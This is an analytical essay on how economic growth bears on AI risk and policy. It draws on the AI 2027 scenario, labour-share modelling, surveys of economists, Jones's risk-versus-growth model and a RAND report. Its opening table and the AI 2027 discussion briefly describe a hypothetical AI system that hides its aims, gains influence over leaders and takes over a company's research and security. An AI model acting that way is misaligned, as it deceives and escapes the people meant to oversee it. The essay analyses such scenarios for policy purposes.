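| Neither fast growth nor rising AI revenue | AI takes over the research inside OpenBrain. China steals one of its models. AI becomes able to help attackers hack computers or design biological weapons. An AI system hides its aims and gains influence over people in power. |
| Rising AI revenue or investment | OpenBrain keeps adding computing power and data centres. Shares in AI companies boom. |
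| Fast growth of the whole economy | GDP balloons. Tax revenue soars and most people live on a generous basic income. Robots and factories fill the special economic zones. |

In June 2027, OpenBrain uses 6 percent of its computing power to run 250,000 copies of its best system and another 25 percent for experiments. Once it owns the chips, it can do this research without selling anything to the rest of the economy, but it needs investors' money to buy more chips.

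In AI 2027, Chinese agents copy OpenBrain's model in under two hours. Someone who wants to misuse such a model doesn't need customers, factories or retrained staff, so they could do enormous damage even in a year of ordinary economic growth.

The AI's political influence doesn't depend on GDP either. From mid-2027, OpenBrain's managers increasingly take the AI's advice on strategy, including how to deal with the government. By the autumn, the newest system runs much of the company's daily work and its cybersecurity. Six of the ten people on the oversight committee then vote to keep using it, two months before the story mentions GDP.

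By contrast, the White House could afford its aid to displaced workers without a boom. It offers job training and unemployment insurance in August 2027, almost a year before tax revenue soars. Supporting five million people at $50,000 each for a year would cost $250 billion, less than 1 percent of US GDP. But the "generous" basic income does need very fast growth if it means, on one reading, $50,000 a year for every adult. That would cost about $13.5 trillion, or 40 percent of what GDP would be in 2030 without AI.

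Filling whole regions with factories would produce an economic boom, but an AI system trying to do without people might first need only enough robots to run power stations, data centres and chip plants. In the story, factories produce a million robots in one month. At Binder's rate of four workers per robot, these could do the work of four million people, or about 2.5 percent of US jobs. Replacing people in a few vital industries would therefore require far less growth than the story describes, although chip production depends on suppliers in many countries.

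### Would weak growth before a takeover count against the story?

Slow economic growth may not rule out dangerous AI, because the most dangerous systems may not be for sale. In the AI 2027 scenario, OpenBrain's research is already accelerating by May 2027, but the company has not released its two most advanced models, and officials expect this to delay job losses. AI may also be much better at software and hacking, where a computer can quickly check the result, than at most paid work. In 2026, AI helped prove the Riemann hypothesis while US productivity grew at its usual rate.

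There is also a case that weak growth would make the scenario less plausible. In the story, GDP grows sharply within five months of the release of a cheap AI worker, so if that didn't happen, the story's own forecast would be wrong. Weak growth would also be some evidence that AI is less capable or reliable than it looks. AI companies have strong reasons to sell a system that outperforms their own staff, so if customers gain little from the best products, the technology itself may be falling short. If it cannot reliably run an insurance office, it might also struggle to deceive a government.

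An example with invented numbers shows how much weak growth should change someone's mind. Suppose a reader gives a 20 percent chance that a company will have AI capable of a takeover by the end of 2028. The reader thinks growth below 3 percent in 2028 is 95 percent likely without such AI and 40 percent likely with it. If growth is that weak, the reader should lower the 20 percent estimate to about 10 percent. But if the company would probably keep such a system to itself, weak growth might be 80 percent likely even with it, and the estimate should fall only to about 17 percent.

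Weak growth would therefore mean the published dates for the boom were wrong, but it would only moderately reduce the danger. The size of that reduction depends on what companies keep in-house, which national accounts do not measure.

Growth also affects the story through politics. Well before the boom, 60 percent of the public disapproves of OpenBrain. If AI took many jobs without producing a windfall to share, voters might force the government to stop the race.

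### Who gains in the Anthropic Institute's scenarios

Korinek and colleagues calculate how the gains from AI would divide between workers and the owners of capital. These are their results for 2030, with incomes compared to an economy without AI:

| | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unemployment, all workers | 3.9% | 4.6% | 11.9% |
| Unemployment, cognitive workers | 2.9% | 4.5% | 17.9% |
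| Labour share of income | 59.4% | 56.1% | 45.2% |
| Total labour income | +0.6% | +1.4% | +0.5% |
| Total pay of cognitive occupations | −0.3% | −4.6% | −31.0% |
| Capital income | +3.1% | +18.9% | +81.4% |

In the extreme scenario, the labour share falls by a quarter while GDP rises by a third, so workers as a group earn about as much as they would have without AI. Nearly all of the extra output goes to the owners of capital.

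Although the total is unchanged, workers in different occupations fare very differently. Wages in cognitive occupations, such as accounting, are 11.5 percent lower than they would have been, and fewer people work in those occupations. Wages in all other occupations, such as electrical work, are 33.6 percent higher, because the model does not include robots and more of the economy's spending goes to the work that people still do.

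The modest scenario calls for little new policy, because unemployment is only a tenth of a percentage point above its normal level of 3.8 percent and existing benefits can handle that increase. In the substantial scenario, unemployment among cognitive workers rises by more than half, but total unemployment stays below 5 percent, so a government that watched only the total could miss the problem.

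### Taxes and income support

In *AI 2027*, tax revenue grows as fast as GDP. That would not happen automatically in the extreme scenario if the government taxed wages more heavily than capital. Suppose it collects 30 percent of labour income and 20 percent of capital income. If GDP without AI is 100, labour receives 60 and capital 40, and revenue is:

0.30 × 60 + 0.20 × 40 = 26

With AI, GDP is 132. Labour income is still about 60 and capital income is about 73, so revenue is:

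0.30 × 60 + 0.20 × 73 = 32.6

Revenue rises by 25 percent while GDP rises by 32 percent. The actual gap could be larger, because governments usually don't tax the part of capital income that pays for replacing worn-out equipment.

Korinek and colleagues calculate that a transfer of about 9 percent of GDP would keep cognitive workers' income where it would have been without AI. That is about $4 trillion a year, roughly the size of Social Security and Medicare combined. After the transfer, the rest of the economy would still be more than 20 percent richer. In the example above, the extra tax revenue would cover only a little over half of the transfer. Even an economy growing 15 percent a year would therefore need higher taxes, new borrowing or public ownership of capital to compensate these workers fully. If higher taxes on capital discourage investment, however, machines stay scarce and wages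 fall.

Slower growth can make it harder to compensate workers for lost income. In another version of the model, Korinek and colleagues combine the substantial scenario's AI with the extreme scenario's job losses and a limited supply of capital. GDP rises by 7.2 percent, but total labour income falls. Compensating cognitive workers would take 84 percent of the GDP gain, compared with a little over a third in the extreme scenario. The need for income support depends on how many people lose work and how little they can earn elsewhere, while growth mainly determines how easily a country can pay for it.

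The right kind of support also depends on how quickly wages adjust. In the extreme scenario, if wages adjusted at once, only 2.6 percent of cognitive workers would be unemployed, but their wages would be 42 percent lower than without AI. If wages adjusted very slowly, they would be 3 percent higher than without AI, but 24 percent of cognitive workers would be out of work. Unemployment benefits would miss most of the harm in the first case because it would come from lower pay, which wage insurance would address by paying part of the difference between an old salary and a lower new one.

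### Retraining and the policies people support

Retraining is worth little if nobody needs a new job, or if machines can do the new job too. In the extreme scenario it could be very valuable, because physical occupations need workers and pay much better. But moving into them is hard. Among unemployed people who find work, 28 percent of sales and office staff leave cognitive occupations, compared with only 10 percent of managers and professionals. Cognitive employment would also fall by more than a fifth in three and a half years, perhaps faster than colleges could train people.

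Karger and colleagues asked their respondents about six policies. Four of them would directly help workers or households:

| Policy | Support among economists | Support among the public | Economists' forecast of the change in labour force participation by 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retraining worth up to $25,000 a year for two years | 71.8% | 78.5% | +0.5 to +1 point |
| Unemployment benefits of 75% of the old salary for up to 18 months, plus wage insurance | 62.3% | 64.0% | None |
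| A basic income of $1,000 a month for every adult | 37.4% | 47.9% | −2 points |
| A federal job paying at least $15 an hour for any adult who wants one | 13.7% | 57.1% | +1 to +2 points |

The other two were a tax on heavy users of electricity for AI and a "Manhattan Project" that would spend 0.4 percent of GDP a year on AI research and infrastructure. Economists expected the Manhattan Project to raise growth the most, but only by 0.2 to 0.3 percentage points, so by their estimates none of the six policies would turn slow growth into fast growth.

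The survey asked economists about their support without specifying how fast AI would progress, so these answers don't show what they would support in a boom. In written comments, some respondents said rapid progress would make a basic income inevitable. Several economists doubted that retraining and similar programmes could keep up with automation.

The survey's basic income of $12,000 a year would cost about $3.2 trillion annually, or 9.6 percent of GDP in 2030 without AI and 7.3 percent in the extreme scenario. Faster growth lowers that share, but the payment would still replace only a small part of a professional's lost salary.

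Inequality could also become a serious problem without a growth boom. If AI progressed rapidly, the median economist expected growth of only 3.5 percent, but still expected the labour share to fall from about 55 to 45 percent by 2050 and the richest tenth of households to own 80 percent of wealth, up from 71 percent. Korinek and colleagues measure the labour share differently.

### How much risk faster growth could justify

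People also cite growth as a reason to develop AI quickly despite its dangers. Charles Jones's *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023; published in *American Economic Review: Insights* in 2024) calculates how much risk of human extinction would be worth taking for faster growth.

In the simplest model, each year of using advanced AI raises everyone's consumption by a fixed percentage but carries a fixed chance of killing everyone. Another year of use is worthwhile as long as:

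yearly growth > yearly risk × value of a year of life

Jones values a year of life in the United States at about $250,000, roughly six times average annual consumption per person. If AI carries a 1 percent risk of death each year, it has to raise consumption by more than 6 percent a year to be worth using. If the risk is 2 percent, even 10 percent growth is too little.

As people get richer, they have more to lose, so at some point they should stop. When that happens depends on γ, which measures how quickly an extra dollar loses value, as in the interest-rate formula. Jones works through growth of 10 percent. The 30 percent column applies the same equations, with the risk still at 1 percent a year:

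| | Growth of 10% | Growth of 30% |
|---|---|---|
| γ = 1 | Use AI for 40 years, with a 33% chance of extinction | Use AI for 80 years, with a 55% chance |
| γ = 2 | Use AI for 4.5 years, with a 4% chance | Use AI for 5 years, with a 5% chance |

With γ at 1, a doubling of income is worth the same to a rich person as to a poor one, so people keep accepting the risk from AI for decades. At 30 percent growth, they stop only after consumption has multiplied 26 billion times, which is a good reason to distrust this version of the model. With γ at 2, extra consumption soon adds little to well-being, and tripling the growth rate barely changes how much risk is worth taking. If AI produced three times the growth but was also three times as dangerous, the acceptable total risk would stay the same.

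A second model treats extinction as a one-time gamble when society adopts AI. With γ at 2, a risk of up to 4.9 percent is acceptable in return for permanent growth of 10 percent instead of 2 percent. By the same equation, growth of 4 percent would justify a risk of 2.5 percent, and even unlimited consumption would justify only 7.1 percent. Longer lives raise the acceptable risk much more. If AI also halved death rates, so that people lived to about 200 on average, the acceptable risk at 10 percent growth would rise from 4.9 to 29 percent.

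The strongest economic reason to accept danger is therefore medical progress, which depends on slow clinical trials as well as better AI. Jones says the yearly risks are made up for illustration, and the models leave out spending on safety. If waiting a few years could make AI much safer, going ahead immediately could be a mistake even when the risk is below these limits.

### RAND's economy that is three times larger

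*Quantifying AI's Economic Potential* (Sytsma, 2025), a report for the US research organisation RAND, estimates what a country would give up by restricting AI. In "Tool World", AI only helps people work. In "Agent World", it can replace workers and researchers, and firms can create more AI agents by buying computing power. Across 1,000 simulations from 2025 to 2045, growth averages 2.0 percent a year in Tool World and 5.8 percent in Agent World.

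The report variously describes Agent World's economy in 2045 as three times, 3.6 times and nearly four times the size of Tool World's. Compounding the average growth rates gives a much smaller number:

(1.058 ÷ 1.020)^20 = 2.1

The larger figure is the average of the size ratios in the individual simulations, a few of which are very large. It is not an arithmetic error. Suppose that Agent World grows 4.6 percent a year in nine simulations out of ten and 16.6 percent in the tenth. The average growth rate is 5.8 percent. After 20 years, Agent World is 1.65 times as large as Tool World in the first nine and 14.5 times as large in the tenth, so the average ratio is 2.9. The extremes are larger in the actual simulations, which raises the average ratio to about 3.6.

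The median difference in growth is 2.6 percentage points, so in a typical simulation Agent World ends up about 65 percent larger. That is still a huge gain, but "three times larger" overstates the usual result. The size of the gain depends most on how many AI agents a given amount of computing can run. Sytsma varies this input by a factor of 1,000 and calls it highly speculative.

Agent World also assumes that developers have already made autonomous AI safe, so the simulations can show what safe autonomous AI might be worth, but not whether building it now is worth the danger. Sytsma estimates that the safety of Tool World would have to be worth 1.2 to 2.8 times a year's GDP to make up for the growth lost through 2045.

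The lower of those sums is about $32 trillion, or $94,000 for each American. Jones values preventing one death at $10 million. At that value, restricting AI would be worthwhile if it lowered the chance of everyone in the country dying by about one percentage point. The higher sum would require a reduction of about two points, and counting gains after 2045 raises the range to between two and six. A country could therefore accept the high growth estimate and still choose to restrict AI, if it thought autonomous systems added that much risk.

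### When institutions set the pace

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan argue that changes in people and organisations, more than AI's capabilities, will determine how quickly AI affects society. They still consider AI transformative and expect it to keep improving quickly. They take seriously the possibility that AI will automate AI research, but don't assume that this would end in superintelligence. They describe a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and its performance on open-ended ones.

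Their view fits the evidence on growth so far. AI has made great progress in mathematics and programming, but most firms use it for little of their work. If they are right, reforming licensing, public services and liability law could raise growth more than another improvement in the models would.

The argument works less well for dangers that don't depend on an economic boom. A criminal group can use an AI system the day it gets a copy, even if a hospital may take years to approve one. An AI company can automate its own research without waiting for regulators or customers to change. Kapoor and his co-authors partly answer this by calling societal resilience the most neglected defence against AI's risks. Secure software and well-prepared hospitals would limit the damage from an attack whether or not the economy was booming.

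The table below applies these results to particular policies. Slow growth means roughly the growth in the modest scenario, and fast growth means growth at least as fast as in the extreme scenario. If growth falls between the two, governments would need milder versions of several policies.

| Policy | Sound under | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Protect AI models from theft and test whether they help with cyber or biological attacks | Every growth assumption | An attacker needs one capable model, not a changed economy. |
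| Require AI companies to report on powerful systems they use only internally | Every growth assumption | Research could accelerate long before GDP does. |
| Make software, hospitals and other vital services harder to disrupt | Every growth assumption | This also protects against ordinary hackers and pandemics. |
| Provide unemployment and wage insurance that expands as job losses rise | Every growth assumption | It costs little if few people lose work, and is ready if many do. |
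| Plan public debt on ordinary growth | Every growth assumption | An unexpected boom makes debt easier to repay, while a boom that never comes could cause a debt crisis. |
| Shift a large part of taxation from wages to capital | Only fast growth | The labour share falls by 15 points in the extreme scenario but by less than one in the modest scenario, where the tax could discourage useful investment. |
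| Pay every adult enough to live on comfortably | Only fast growth | At $50,000 each, this would take 40 percent of GDP in 2030 without AI. |
| Cap the growth of industry or the number of AI workers, as in *AI 2040* | Only fast growth | An economy growing 2 or 3 percent a year would never reach the cap. |
| Rely mainly on retraining to help displaced workers | Only slow growth | Few people need new jobs, and other occupations can absorb them. Explosive growth would require robots that could take those jobs too. |
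| Subsidise firms to adopt AI | Only slow growth | Subsidies could bring forward gains that firms are slow to pursue, but in a boom they would speed up job losses. |
| Leave taxes and benefits as they are | Only slow growth | Unemployment and the labour share barely change. |
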